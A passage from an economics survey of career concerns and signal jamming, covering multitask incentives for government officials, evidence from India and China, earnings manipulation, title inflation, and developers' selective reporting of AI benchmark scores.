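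Cetemen and Ozdenoren model what happens after hiring, when early work both demonstrates skill and builds it. Where the rules allow, workers can buy AI tokens, convert them into output and submit it as their own. Under "closed credit", they can neither buy tokens nor sell output, and they work too hard because each tries to distinguish herself from less able workers. If they can buy but not sell, as in education, less able workers buy some of their output. In the equilibrium where evaluators can still tell workers apart, these purchases raise the standard that abler workers must meet. Buyers work less than under closed credit, while the ablest workers buy nothing and work harder, unless tokens are very cheap.

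In the open market, workers can also sell what they produce. Once AI is abundant, a token costs as much as a unit of output sells for. An hour of work then saves or earns a worker that price, whatever she submits to her evaluators. Evaluators see only her submission, so she ignores the skill that the hour would build, and every worker builds too little skill or at best just enough. Watermarks that identify AI output would restore the link between submissions and effort for workers who do not sell. If nobody can sell, watermarks would close the token market.

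Both papers assume that workers know their own ability, so the predictions about who will write better applications or buy more output do not apply to the career-concerns model. The weak incentive to build skill still does, because in either model evaluators pay for the skill they infer, and a worker who secretly builds less skill gets the same pay for the same submission. If applications become uninformative, employers know less about the ability of the people they hire, as if they had lost the aptitude test. They should then put more weight on early results, which would strengthen a new worker's incentive as long as AI has not made those results uninformative too.

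## Several tasks and unclear missions in government agencies

An employer can use a bonus to supplement career incentives only if the contract can specify the result to be rewarded. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) explains why many government agencies produce no such result. A company's owners broadly want profit, which accountants can measure. The US Department of State is supposed to promote the country's security and well-being, but nobody can reliably measure its success. The Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, but what is reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and the weather. Agencies also have few similar organizations to be compared with. Shareholders can judge General Motors against Ford, while a national tax authority has only foreign counterparts.

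Rewarding the measurable part of a job may make the rest worse. A collector who earns a share of the taxes he brings in may harass taxpayers, and a postal service that cuts costs without slowing down will make more mistakes. Tirole therefore expected bonuses in government to be weak, and careers to matter at least as much as in private firms. Officials work for promotion, re-election or a later job in the private sector. These prospects motivate them only if the people who decide their future can see the results of their work and learn something about their ability from them. Having several tasks makes it harder to learn about ability from results.

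### The cost of spreading effort

Suppose an official has n tasks. Her result on each is her ability, plus the effort she puts into that task, plus noise that is independent across tasks. Ability and each noise term have a variance of 1, and the prior mean is 0. Her reputation is then a plain average of the prior and the n results, each with conjectured effort subtracted, just as it was for a manager with several years of results:

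reputation = sum of the n adjusted results / (1 + n)

With n tasks, an extra unit of effort on any one of them adds one unit to the sum and therefore 1/(1 + n) to her reputation. This return is 1/2 with one task, 1/3 with two and 1/5 with four. It falls because each extra result has the same effect as the aptitude test in the previous section.

The effect of extra tasks on an official's total effort depends on whether the tasks tire her jointly or separately. If her disutility is half the square of her total effort, she works until that total equals the return, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the number of tasks rises from one to four. If each task had a separate disutility, her total would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Extra tasks therefore reduce total effort when they compete for the same working day, as most of an official's tasks do.

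Specialisation raises total effort. Four officials who each handle one task supply a total effort of 2, but they would supply only 0.8 if each handled all four tasks in a quarter of the country. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) conclude in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* that multiple missions impair incentives and that specialisation raises them. However, evaluators learn more about the ability of generalists, which matters to whoever chooses the next head of the agency. The remaining variance of the belief about ability is 0.2 for a generalist and 0.5 for a specialist.

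Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, found that officials who share responsibility for tasks have weaker career incentives than officials who are each responsible for a single task. They add that sharing can still be better when career incentives would otherwise be too strong.

Their model also changes the advice about bonuses. A hospital can pay a doctor for the number of patients she treats but not for the quality of her care, which other hospitals hear about through professional networks. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 on either task, and each unit on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other by 0.5. If her career return is 0.1 on quantity and 0.6 on quality, the best bonus for quantity is 0.7. If the return on quality rises to 0.8, the best bonus also rises to 0.8, because rewarding quantity now does less damage to quality.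 In the single-task model of Gibbons and Murphy, by contrast, stronger career concerns reduce the bonus an employer needs to pay.

### Missions that confirm themselves

When effort simply adds to output, performance on a neglected task still reveals ability. In many jobs effort does not work this way, and a neglected task reveals little. Tirole gives the example of a government lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible. The economic quality of the cases he selects reveals little about his talent, because he was not trying to select them well. Superiors who understand this ignore case quality when they decide on promotions, so neglecting it does not hurt his career.

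Tirole represented this by multiplying effort by ability. In a two-task version, the official divides one unit of effort between the tasks, and each result is ability times the effort spent on that task, plus noise. If evaluators expect efforts of e₁ and e₂, and all variances are 1, then

weight on result 1 = e₁ / (1 + e₁² + e₂²)

The weight on a task is zero if evaluators think the official ignored it. If average ability is 2, a unit of effort produces two units of output on average, and the official's gain from effort on each task is as follows.

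| Division that evaluators expect | Gain per unit of effort, task 1 | Gain per unit of effort, task 2 | Official's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on task 1 | 1.00 | 0 | All on task 1 |
| 60% on task 1, 40% on task 2 | 0.79 | 0.53 | All on task 1 |
| Half on each | 0.67 | 0.67 | Any division |
| All on task 2 | 0 | 1.00 | All on task 2 |

Concentrating on either task is an equilibrium. A 60/40 division of effort in favour of task 1 is not, because an official whom evaluators expect to favour task 1 does best to abandon task 2 entirely. Career concerns therefore can't sustain a 60/40 division, even if it would serve the public best. An equal split is possible but fragile. Tirole points out that if officials have even slight private preferences between the tasks, they will all specialise in one or the other, and evaluators can no longer expect an equal split.

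The even split looks worse still when the official also chooses how hard to work. With the usual cost of half the square of total effort, a single mission supports an effort of 1, where the gain equals the marginal cost. Under an even split, the gain at that effort is only 0.67, so she works less. Evaluators then learn less from her results, which lowers the gain further, and her effort eventually falls to zero. With an average ability of 3, an even split supports an effort of 1, but a single mission supports 1.41. As in Gan and Li's project example, there is also an equilibrium with no effort.

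Tirole linked the theory to *Bureaucracy* (1989), in which the political scientist James Q. Wilson described agencies that had a strong sense of mission and gave perfunctory attention to tasks outside it. For example, diplomats took little interest in the security of their embassies, and admirals who had risen through service on aircraft carriers did not press for more minesweepers. Wilson's cases fit the model well, but they could also be explained by staff preferring some tasks to others.

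A mission that combines several goals can be stable in some jobs. An official has a reason to divide her effort between two tasks if she can prove high ability only by succeeding at both. If success at either one is enough, her safest choice is to put all her effort into one.

### Fuzzy missions

A mission is fuzzy when outsiders don't know which task the official was pursuing. Suppose half the officials are able and half are ordinary, and each can attend properly to only one of two tasks. An able official succeeds at that task with probability 0.8, and an ordinary one with probability 0.4. Both types succeed at the neglected task with probability 0.2.

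If evaluators know the mission is task 1, they ignore task 2 and judge the official like the new managers in the first section, whose chance of being able was 0.67 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. Effort raises the average chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, so effort adds 0.4 × (0.67 − 0.25), or about 0.17, to the official's expected reputation.

Now suppose that half of the officials pursue each task and evaluators cannot tell who pursues which. If an official succeeds at task 1 and fails at task 2, the probability that he was pursuing task 1 is 0.86, but he may have been pursuing task 2 and succeeded at task 1 by luck. Evaluators put the chance that he is able at 0.61 in either case. An official who succeeds only at his mission therefore gets slightly less credit than before, while one who succeeds only at the other task gets 0.61 instead of 0.25. Effort now adds only 0.12 to expected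 reputation, although each official still works on a single task. Tirole reported the same pattern in the examples that he and Dewatripont had worked out, and Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that a lack of focus does more harm when the mission is fuzzy.

### Who sets the mission

Since several missions can be self-fulfilling, something outside the model has to select one. Tirole suggested that a law or a forceful leader can do this by giving officials and evaluators the same expectation. Gifford Pinchot, for example, made managing forests the mission of the US Forest Service, which could instead have only studied them. Wilson reports that the Social Security Administration's goal of paying benefits on time and accurately also worked well. A small immediate reward may help select a mission, but immediate pressures can also defeat one. Prison officers, for example, spend their days controlling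 inmates even if the statute calls for rehabilitation.

An agency's mission can also come from the professions it hires. At the Federal Trade Commission, lawyers emphasise the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress future employers in its own field. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. By the same reasoning, an agency that hires from only one profession also misses the issues that profession tends to overlook.

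They also conclude that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy. This makes sense if politicians supervise agencies more closely when career concerns do less to motivate officials. Tirole cites estimates that the manager of a US weapons programme spends 30 to 50 percent of his time defending it within the Defense Department and before Congress. However, weapons programmes also attract supervision for other reasons, including their cost.

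Officials may not want a clear mission. If an official's current salary is fixed and she does not know her ability, a mission only draws her into the rat race that Holmstrom described. But an official who knows she is able may welcome the chance to show it. Tirole conjectured that this helps explain why some agencies refuse new tasks, even though a well-known theory holds that bureaucrats try to expand their agencies. He conceded that fear of more oversight or competition for resources might explain the refusals better.

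### Career officials and elected politicians

Who should perform a task also depends on the kind of career at stake. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) compared elected politicians with independent officials. They found officials preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain whether the policymaker has the required ability.

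A simple calculation shows why uncertainty about ability can favour the official. She wants to look as able as possible, so her return to effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the variance of ability rises from 1 to 4, as the manager's did in the two-year example. A politician wants to look better than the average challenger, and a little extra effort helps him only if the contest is close. A wider spread of ability makes close contests rarer, so if winning is worth 1, his return falls from 0.28 to 0.18 over the same range. The levels depend on how much each values success, but the two returns move in opposite directions.

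Alesina and Tabellini reached no general answer for redistribution, because much depends on what instructions society can give the official. But politicians prefer to keep redistributive policies for themselves. The working-paper version, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), adds that politicians suit tasks where good policy requires compensating the losers, provided small, powerful interests do not have large stakes in the outcome. Elections also create a risk of pandering, which a later section covers.

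### Evidence from India and China

The Indian Administrative Service, an elite corps of about 3,600 officers, offers an unusually good test of promotion incentives. Officers qualify for promotion by length of service, and the top pay scale requires at least 30 years. Until 1998 they had to retire at 58, so anyone who joined at 28 or older had almost no chance of reaching that scale. It pays on average 25 percent more than the one below and raises the officer's pension.

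Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *The Glittering Prizes*, asked politicians, journalists, business associations, civil society groups and other civil servants in 14 states to rate officers they knew on a scale of 1 to 5, which produced 17,753 ratings of effectiveness for 1,472 officers. Among officers who joined before 1998, each additional year of age at entry lowered the rating by 0.013 points, with a standard error of 0.006. An officer who joined at 30 therefore scored about 0.1 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, below one who joined at 22.

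Older recruits may differ in other ways, so Bertrand and colleagues used the sharp fall in the chance of reaching the top between entry ages of 24 and 27. With age held constant, going from no chance of reaching the top to certainty was associated with a gain of 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.14. They also studied a reform that raised the retirement age to 60 in 1998. Among later recruits, the penalty for joining older disappeared. The estimated change was 0.031 points per year of age, or 0.067 with further controls, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

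Raters may also think better of officers who seem destined for the top, so the evidence on suspensions is valuable. Officers with blocked careers were more likely than others to be suspended before the reform, but not after it. The comparison includes only officers who had joined before the reform, so a change in the kind of people who joined can't explain the result.

But promotion need not reward ability. In *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess found that people rated Indian officers who served in their home states as more corrupt, yet these officers were more likely to be promoted late in their careers. Incoming chief ministers favoured officers from their own home district. *Traveling Agents* models how junior officers may respond by investing in loyalty to a politician instead of skill.

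Researchers disagree about whether China rewards officials for economic growth at all. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that faster growth made promotion more likely and dismissal less likely. Many economists took this as evidence that competition for promotion drove local officials to pursue growth. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), examined the party ranks of Central Committee members and found no reward for growth, although factional ties, education and revenue collection did matter. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), partly reconciled these results by finding a stronger link between economic performance and promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones.

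A link between growth and promotion would not by itself show that officials worked harder because of it. The Indian study comes closer to showing an effect on effort, because Bertrand and colleagues could observe what happened after the retirement reform changed officers' prospects. Neither body of work tests mission clarity. Growth is a clear mission in Tirole's sense, but the Chinese studies test whether superiors reward it and do not compare officials who have clear and unclear missions. Indian officers move between very different departments, staying 16 months on average, and the reform did not change this rotation. A direct test would have to change the number or clarity of officials' tasks while keeping their chances of promotion the same.

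## Firms that distort evidence of their quality, including AI developers

The managers and officials in the earlier sections influence evidence about themselves, but a firm can also interfere with evidence about a rival. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) uses this to explain some price wars. In the model, a new entrant to a market does not know how profitable it will be, so it uses its early profit to decide whether to stay. An established competitor wants it to leave. The competitor has no secrets about its own costs or character, but it can secretly cut its prices to reduce the entrant's profit.

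Suppose the entrant's first-year profit is its lasting profitability, minus the loss from the price cut, plus noise. Profitability and noise each have a variance of 1. Profitability is measured relative to what the entrant could earn elsewhere and averages 0, so the entrant should stay if its estimate of profitability after a year is above 0. If it expects a price cut to take away 0.56, it adds 0.56 back to its profit before it judges the market.

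The incumbent gains 2 if the entrant leaves, and lowering the entrant's profit by a costs the incumbent a²/2 in revenue. Each extra unit of lost profit raises the probability of exit by about 0.28, which is worth 0.56 to the incumbent, so the incumbent cuts prices until the entrant's profit falls by 0.56. The entrant expects this and adds 0.56 back when it judges the market, so it leaves half the time, as it would if no price cut had been made or expected. If the incumbent kept its prices up and the entrant still added back 0.56, the entrant would overrate the market and leave only 35 percent of the time. The incumbent would save 0.16 in revenue but lose 0.31 in expected gains.

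Customers get a year of low prices, and the entrant makes no systematic error. The harm may come before entry, because a firm that expects a poor first year may never enter. *Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* discusses how to prove such cases in court, as well as the related tactic of disrupting a rival's test market.

The entrant's correction is less effective if the incumbent knows more about the market. Rasmusen (1997) studied an incumbent that knows the market's size when the entrant doesn't. In some equilibria, the entrant sees the same profits whether the market is large or small, so it learns nothing about the size from them, although its estimate is still right on average.

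### Earnings borrowed from next year

Managers can also distort their own company's earnings. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers care about today's share price, perhaps because a takeover might force them to sell their shares. Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so managers have a reason to raise current earnings. They can do so by cutting customer service, overcharging loyal customers or dropping projects that outsiders cannot see, all of which cost the company more later.

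If managers borrow b from next year's earnings, this year's rise by b and next year's fall by c(b). The first dollar costs 1 + r to repay, where r is the discount rate, and later dollars cost more, so it would be best for the company to borrow nothing. Managers who expect to sell a share π of their stock at the current price borrow until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here α is the weight investors put on the latest earnings. An extra dollar of earnings raises their forecast for every later year by α, which adds α/r to the share price.

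In Stein's model, earnings have a permanent part that drifts and a temporary part, like ability and noise in Holmstrom's model. If both have the same variance, α is 0.62, and with a discount rate of 10 percent an extra dollar of earnings adds $6.18 to the company's value. Managers who expect to sell 5 percent of their shares then borrow until c′(b) is 1.52. They turn down hidden projects that would return less than 52 percent, although any project returning more than 10 percent would be worth doing.

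Investors expect managers to borrow from future earnings. A company that borrows b and repays c(b) every year reports earnings that are too low by c(b) − b, and investors add the difference back. The share price is therefore right, but the company has still lost the projects it gave up in order to borrow. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would both do better if managers didn't borrow and investors didn't suspect them of it, but managers would exploit investors who trusted them.

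Share prices tend to rise when companies announce investments, but this can happen even if managers invest too little. If managers approve only projects that return more than 52 percent, investors should welcome news of any project that passes. This undermines a popular defence of the stock market, in which some economists took the price rises as evidence that managers have no reason to invest too little.

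Stein also argued that start-ups face less of this pressure because their current earnings reveal little about their future. This is only partly true in his formula. If α is zero, the required return in the example falls to 16 percent, but it stays above 10 percent because managers who sell shares avoid part of next year's cost.

Stein's best illustration is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in outside technology firms. Until 1985 those firms' losses did not appear in its income statement. After an accounting change forced it to report them, its outside investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing faster than sales. This is only one company, and it may have cut back because its earlier investments did poorly. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies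 require returns above their cost of capital and give up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. These findings fit the prediction, though managers may also demand high returns because they distrust their colleagues' optimistic forecasts.

### Job titles and the cost of checking

Outsiders in these models can correct for the distortion but cannot observe what it hides. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (Chen, Waldman and Yin, 2026) presents a model in which they can pay to observe it. The model concerns job-title inflation, the practice of giving impressive titles to people who do routine work.

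A worker's first employer learns her ability by watching her for a year, then decides whether to make her a manager. If rivals can see that decision, they infer that managers are able and try to hire them, so the employer has to pay managers more and therefore promotes too few people. But if rivals see only job titles, the employer can call everyone a manager, and a rival has to interview a worker to find out what she does.

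Suppose a real manager is worth 100 to an outside firm and a routine worker is worth 70. With honest titles, promotion raises the wage by 30. If everyone has the same title and an interview costs 10, a rival can offer a real manager only 90, so promotion raises the wage by 20. If an interview costs 40, nobody pays for one, and promotion doesn't raise the wage. The example holds fixed who gets promoted, which also changes in the full model. Interviews almost never take place in the main equilibrium because hardly anyone changes firms, but their cost still limits what rivals can offer.

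The lower premium usefully gives the employer less reason to hold back promotions. Workers also enjoy the title, and competition for new workers returns the employer's savings to them in their starting wages. But young workers invest in skills partly for the pay rise that comes with promotion, so a lower premium weakens their incentive to invest. Chen and colleagues found that title inflation can make workers worse off when these investments are very productive and interviews are expensive. Unlike signal jamming in the basic model, title inflation destroys information that outsiders would otherwise have had for free.

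### When distortion misleads

An audience that correctly guesses the hidden effort is not deceived, as the two-year example showed. Real audiences may guess wrong, and some may not realise that there is anything to correct for. Kartik and colleagues (2007) point out that traditional equilibrium analysis cannot allow for such false beliefs, so a theory of deception has to include people who take claims at face value. These people will overrate a company that inflates its earnings.

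Evaluators who expect firms to distort their scores can still misjudge individual firms if they don't know how much each one distorts. Suppose half of all firms inflate a score by 2 and the rest don't inflate it. Evaluators who can't tell them apart subtract the average inflation, 1, from every score. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, the unknown inflation adds another 1 to the variance of the noise, and the weight evaluators put on the score falls from one half to one third. They are right about firms as a whole, but on average they overrate inflators by a third of a point and underrate honest firms by the same amount.

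More information is lost when the scale has a maximum. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, someone who has a reason not to lie still almost always claims to be better than she is. Listeners can correct for the exaggeration in moderate claims, but the best people and those just below them all make the highest claims, so listeners cannot tell them apart.

### Muddled information

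The amount of distortion may vary because some firms are better at it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, showed that these differences matter more as the stakes rise. Each agent has a natural action η, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability γ, which determines how cheaply she can do more. Evaluators want to know η but see only the action x that she chooses. In the leading example, she maximises

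s × (evaluators' estimate of η) − (x − η)²/γ

The stakes s measure how much she gains from a better estimate. If evaluators raise their estimate by β for each extra unit of x, the gain from another unit is sβ and its cost is 2(x − η)/γ. Setting these equal gives

x = η + (sβ/2) × γ

Evaluators choose β to fit the data this behaviour produces. If η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1, then

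β = 1/(1 + (sβ/2)²)

The table shows the solution for three levels of stakes.

| Stakes s | Inflation per unit of gaming ability | Share of variation in natural action that x explains | Share of variation in gaming ability that x explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 85% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 80% |

Evaluators subtract the average inflation from x, just as they subtract the effort they expect from a manager, but they cannot subtract each agent's own inflation because they do not know her gaming ability, γ. If all agents were equally good at gaming, higher stakes would raise x without changing how much evaluators learn from it, as in Holmstrom's additive model. When gaming ability varies, a high x at high stakes mainly indicates skill at gaming.

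Frankel and Kartik also found that showing the action to more observers can harm those who already see it. Suppose the stakes on a credit score are 4 when only one lender uses it and 20 when others use it too. With the other users, the score explains 20 percent of the variation that the lender cares about, down from 50 percent.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, proved that a single powerful evaluator can limit the damage by committing to respond less to the data than would seem best once she has it. With stakes of 4, the equilibrium weight is 0.5 and her average squared error is 0.50. If she commits to a weight of 0.42, agents game less and her error falls to 0.46. This commitment is hard to keep because the best weight on the resulting data would be 0.59. A bank that competes with others would be at a disadvantage if it made such a commitment,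 because its rivals would use the data in full.

The theory depends on evaluators caring only about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik note that their advice reverses if the evaluator wants to know γ. This may help explain a result from Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test, which was used either to assess their schools or to decide admission to leading universities. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found that score gaps between rich and poor students widened when admission was at stake, which suggests that wealthy students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college outcomes better. This may be because whatever helps students prepare for a test also helps them at university, or because many students don't try when a test doesn't matter to them. Higher stakes therefore don't necessarily make a score less useful, even if they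 encourage preparation.

### The best of ten scores

AI developers face a similar audience of customers and investors, who judge their models partly by benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common scoring rule). A developer can influence its published score without falsifying any result, by choosing which one to publish.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and reports only the highest score. If each score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest will overstate quality by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise on average. A reader who knows the developer tried ten can subtract this. She then learns more than she would from one test, because the highest of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single score. A reader who assumes there was only one test mistakes the whole 1.54 for quality. A reader who thinks half of all developers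 try ten variants and half try one may subtract 0.77 from every score, which penalises developers who tested once.

Some of the gain from selection can be real. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the noise, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores 2.18 standard deviations of true quality above the average variant, and on average half of that lead reflects higher true quality.

This kind of selection happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons across 243 models. They found that some developers could test several variants privately and withhold the scores of those they did not release. They counted 27 private variants tested by Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama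 4 models, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to measure the effect of noise. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The margins of error on the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points. The best of ten equally good variants would then score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from simulations in which the variants also differ in quality, but their figures conflict. They give about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Either way, part of the gain must come from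 finding variants that voters really prefer.

Developers who test more variants also collect more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed that the operators had shown its models too rarely. This gave them a reason to look for unfairness, but anyone can check the math showing that picking the best of several variants inflates a developer's score.

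LMArena's operators disputed several findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, and argued that new votes quickly remove the selection bias. They also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The Decoder quotes them as saying it is good if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences.

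New votes help because they carry no selection bias. If the score pools them with an equal number of old votes, half the bias remains, and the bias keeps shrinking as more votes come in. But a developer who tests exactly ten variants avoids the label, even though the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations too high. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the operators had not addressed the main problem, that developers could publish only their best score. If all the scores were public, readers could correct for the selection themselves.

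Another complaint was that the model on the leaderboard might differ from the one customers could use. In September, LMArena (2025) published a policy that limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

### Contamination, flawed tests and favourable set-ups

A misleading score can have other causes, which require different remedies. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. This can happen by accident, since popular benchmarks are on the internet and developers train models on huge amounts of text from it.

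In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the audit on its page about the benchmark.

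That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the set. On these tasks, a capable model can lose marks for a valid fix, while a model that has memorized the published fix can pass. The flaws therefore lower some scores and make contamination more valuable. A very high score on such a benchmark is reason to suspect that the model has memorized some answers, but it does not show that anyone deliberately trained the model on them.

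Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, says humans can solve completely. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness that treats all developers alike, and 99.9 percent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

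A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may care more about the 99.9 percent score, while someone comparing it with a rival's model on the standard harness needs the 62.7 percent score. The foundation measured and published both, so readers could see how much the set-up contributed. If a company advertised only the higher score next to a rival's standard score, readers would credit the model with 37 points that came from changing the harness.

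### False claims and the law

These practices differ from lying about what a product does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices statements to investors. In March 2024 it announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. According to the SEC, Delphia said it used machine learning on clients' personal data to choose investments, but had never developed the ability to do so.

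In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought a case that was closer to a dispute over a benchmark. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that the tool was 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general text, and that the company had trained it to classify academic writing. The FTC's proposed order required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

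Penalties of this kind make lying costly, as in Kartik's model, but they deter some distortions better than others. Investigators can establish whether a company's software or its contractors processed an order. But a developer that publishes only the real score of its best variant has made a true statement, and a regulator would have to argue that omitting the other scores made it misleading. Stricter enforcement against false statements may therefore lead some firms to prefer selective true ones.

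### How much of the rise in scores is real

Despite these distortions, progress on AI benchmarks is probably not mostly an illusion. A constant bias raises scores but does not make them climb year after year. A developer that reports the best of ten variants would have to test about a hundred to add one more standard deviation to the bias. Selection can easily change the ranking of models that are a few points apart, as it did with the identical copies on Chatbot Arena, but it cannot produce large, repeated gains.

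Contamination and training for the test are harder to rule out. The ArenaHard experiment shows that a model can double its win rate on one kind of test with little improvement elsewhere. Tests with unpublished questions are better evidence. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent on unpublished tasks, according to the foundation's paper. Astra scored 62.7 percent six months later, so memorising public answers is unlikely to explain the rise. Developers may still have trained their models on similar puzzles, in which case the rise would be real but might overstate progress on other kinds of work.

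Independent testing helps with each problem only if the tester designs it to. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data removes selection bias. For example, a tester could use half the questions to choose among ten variants and publish the winner's score on the other half, which would be noisier but right on average. Keeping the questions secret limits contamination, and running every model in the same harness makes their scores comparable. Neither corrects a test that rejects valid answers. Like the interviews in the job-title model, these checks cost money, so someone has to be willing to pay for them.

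Making a score harder to game may encourage gaming when evaluators use the score to set a price, Gans and Kominers found in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*. Suppose a score is quality plus k times something a developer can inflate, and that quality and the inflatable thing each have a variance of 1. Evaluators put a weight of 1/(1 + k²) on the score, so a unit of inflation earns k/(1 + k²). Cutting k from 3 to 1 makes the score harder to game, but it raises that return from 0.30 to 0.50 because evaluators trust the score more. Cutting k further, to 0.25, lowers the return to 0.24. Gans and Kominers did not find this danger when scores decide who gets a fixed number of places. A partial repair is therefore safer for a benchmark that only ranks models than for one that investors use to value developers.

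## Experts who want to look well informed

Investment analysts and consultants give advice, and clients judge them by comparing that advice with what happens later. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that in general this comparison does not keep experts honest, even though hiding what they know should make them wrong more often.

In their model, an expert receives a private signal about the state, such as whether a new product will sell, and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator later observes the state and uses both the state and the message to update beliefs about the expert's ability, which here means how accurate her signals are. The expert doesn't know her own ability. Economists call advice of this kind cheap talk because every message is equally easy to send and she cannot prove which signal she received. It is reputational because she cares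 only about seeming able and has no stake in the client's decision.

### The two-signal case

In the simplest version, the state and the signal are each either high or low. An expert's ability, t, is a number from 0 to 1, and the expert's signal matches the state with probability (1 + t)/2. Suppose half of experts have an ability of 0.8 and the other half have an ability of 0, which makes the second group's signals no better than coin tosses. Expected ability, E, is then 0.4, and an expert picked at random has a correct signal with probability 0.7.

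If the evaluator believes that the expert reports her signal honestly, a report that matches the state raises the chance that she is able from 0.50 to 0.64. A report that doesn't match lowers it to 0.17. These figures are the same whichever state occurs, so the expert simply wants to maximise her chance of being right. After a low signal she will report "low" only if she considers the low state at least as likely as the high one. If q is the prior probability of the high state, this requires

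(1 − q) × (1 + E)/2 ≥ q × (1 − E)/2

which simplifies to q ≤ (1 + E)/2. The same reasoning for a high signal gives a lower limit, so honest reporting is an equilibrium only if

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

When E is 0.4, the prior must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the position of an expert who has received a low signal.

| Prior probability of high state | Her belief in high state after a low signal | Expected reputation if she reports "low" | Expected reputation if she reports "high" |
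|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

At a prior of 0.8, she still gives the high state a probability of 0.63, so she reports "high". An evaluator who understands this learns nothing from the report, so the expert's reputation stays at 0.50.

The expert thinks the high state is more likely, so "high" is an honest answer about what she expects, but it conceals the evidence that makes her less sure. This can hurt a client who should invest only if the chance of success is above 0.75. An expert who revealed her evidence would move the client's estimate to 0.90 or 0.63, and the client would invest only in the first case. Without that evidence, the client invests every time.

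Other equilibria exist inside the range besides honest reporting. If the evaluator ignores all messages, the expert has no reason to make them informative, so an equilibrium without communication always exists. At a prior of 0.6, another equilibrium has her report two thirds of her low signals honestly and misreport the rest.

### Why advice becomes coarse

When there are only two possible signals, low and high, a slight temptation to lie isn't enough to make an expert report a low signal as high. But most evidence comes in degrees, so an expert can slant a report slightly.

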